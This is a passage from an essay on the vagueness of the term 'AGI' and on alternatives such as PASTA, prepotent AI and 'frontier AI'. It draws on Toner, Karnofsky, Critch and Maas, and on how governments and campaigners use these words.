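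AI became excellent at some things while it remained poor at others, so it met some people's definitions of AGI years before it was likely to meet other people's. According to Briefly, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it might take another decade. If AI had improved evenly, as a child does on the way to becoming an adult, it might have met the different definitions at about the same time.

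This supports the case for narrower terms. Toner recommends that people name the specific milestone they expect to change the world and explain why it would. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI that is as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to keep it running. The first is close to ASARA, and the last resembles the machine economy in ARCHES. She doesn't suggest APS systems, PASTA or prepotent AI, and she quotes Carlsmith only for his joke about "the big AI thing", which she calls her favourite definition of AGI.

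The main argument against the newer terms is that a word can't help people coordinate if they don't know it. Some invented numbers show how this problem compares with vagueness. Suppose everyone knows the word "AGI", but each person uses one of 20 equally common definitions. Two people chosen at random will mean the same thing 5 percent of the time. If a newer term has only one definition but only 10 percent of people know it, the chance that two people both know it is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. About 22 percent of people would have to know the newer term for it to do as well as "AGI".

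People notice when they don't understand an obscure word, an important advantage that the calculation leaves out. Critch's interviewer asked what "prepotent" meant, and Critch explained it. Two people who disagree about "AGI" may never ask what the other means, because both think they already know. Toner is most worried about this kind of misunderstanding, in which one person means an existing model with some tools and another means AI that could run civilisation without people. An unfamiliar term with a definition is therefore probably better for a long report or a careful forecast, but a headline or a short speech may not leave room to explain it.

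Narrower terms can also become vague as AI gets closer to what they describe, as happened with the word "task" in the definition of an APS system. A comment on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a forum post about Toner's essay, raises a similar difficulty by asking when people first became able to design a rocket to the Moon. The answer could be the 1960s, which is the obvious choice, or the Stone Age, when people arguably had the ability and lacked only the right surroundings. Or perhaps people still can't do it, since nobody could design a working rocket alone in a room with a notepad.

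Karnofsky's definition of PASTA leaves the same question open. Suppose today's AI could automate all of science, but only after companies spent ten years building suitable laboratories and software around it. Someone might say that PASTA already existed, or that it would not exist until the laboratories were running. A forecast could change by ten years depending on the answer.

Toner still accepts "superintelligence" as a rough name for AI far beyond today's, because she thinks such AI is too far off for the details to matter yet. But according to the forum post, AI may soon become superintelligent in fields where computers can easily check the answers, even if it progresses more slowly elsewhere. If so, people will disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived, just as they now do about AGI. A reader of Toner's essay also complained that companies and others stretch such words on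 purpose, to claim an impressive achievement.

Campaigners have kept the older words anyway. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, called for closing the gates to "AGI and superintelligence", and the American bill of September 2026 would ban "artificial superintelligence". These words already had a public following. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas" and its former chief scientist led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" The older words may also suit legislators better, because research cited by Maas found that policymakers were more likely than AI researchers to favour definitions of AI based on human-like performance.

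Maas warns that regulators and the public could "drown in the range of terms", and suggests that the field may eventually have to commit to some of them. Governments have already committed to a few. The European Union built part of its AI Act around "general-purpose AI", and Britain organised its 2023 AI summit around "frontier AI". Official use made these terms hard to avoid, but they remain imprecise. Maas lists six definitions of a frontier model, which differ in whether they consider how much computation developers used to train it, how it compares with other models, or how dangerous its abilities are.
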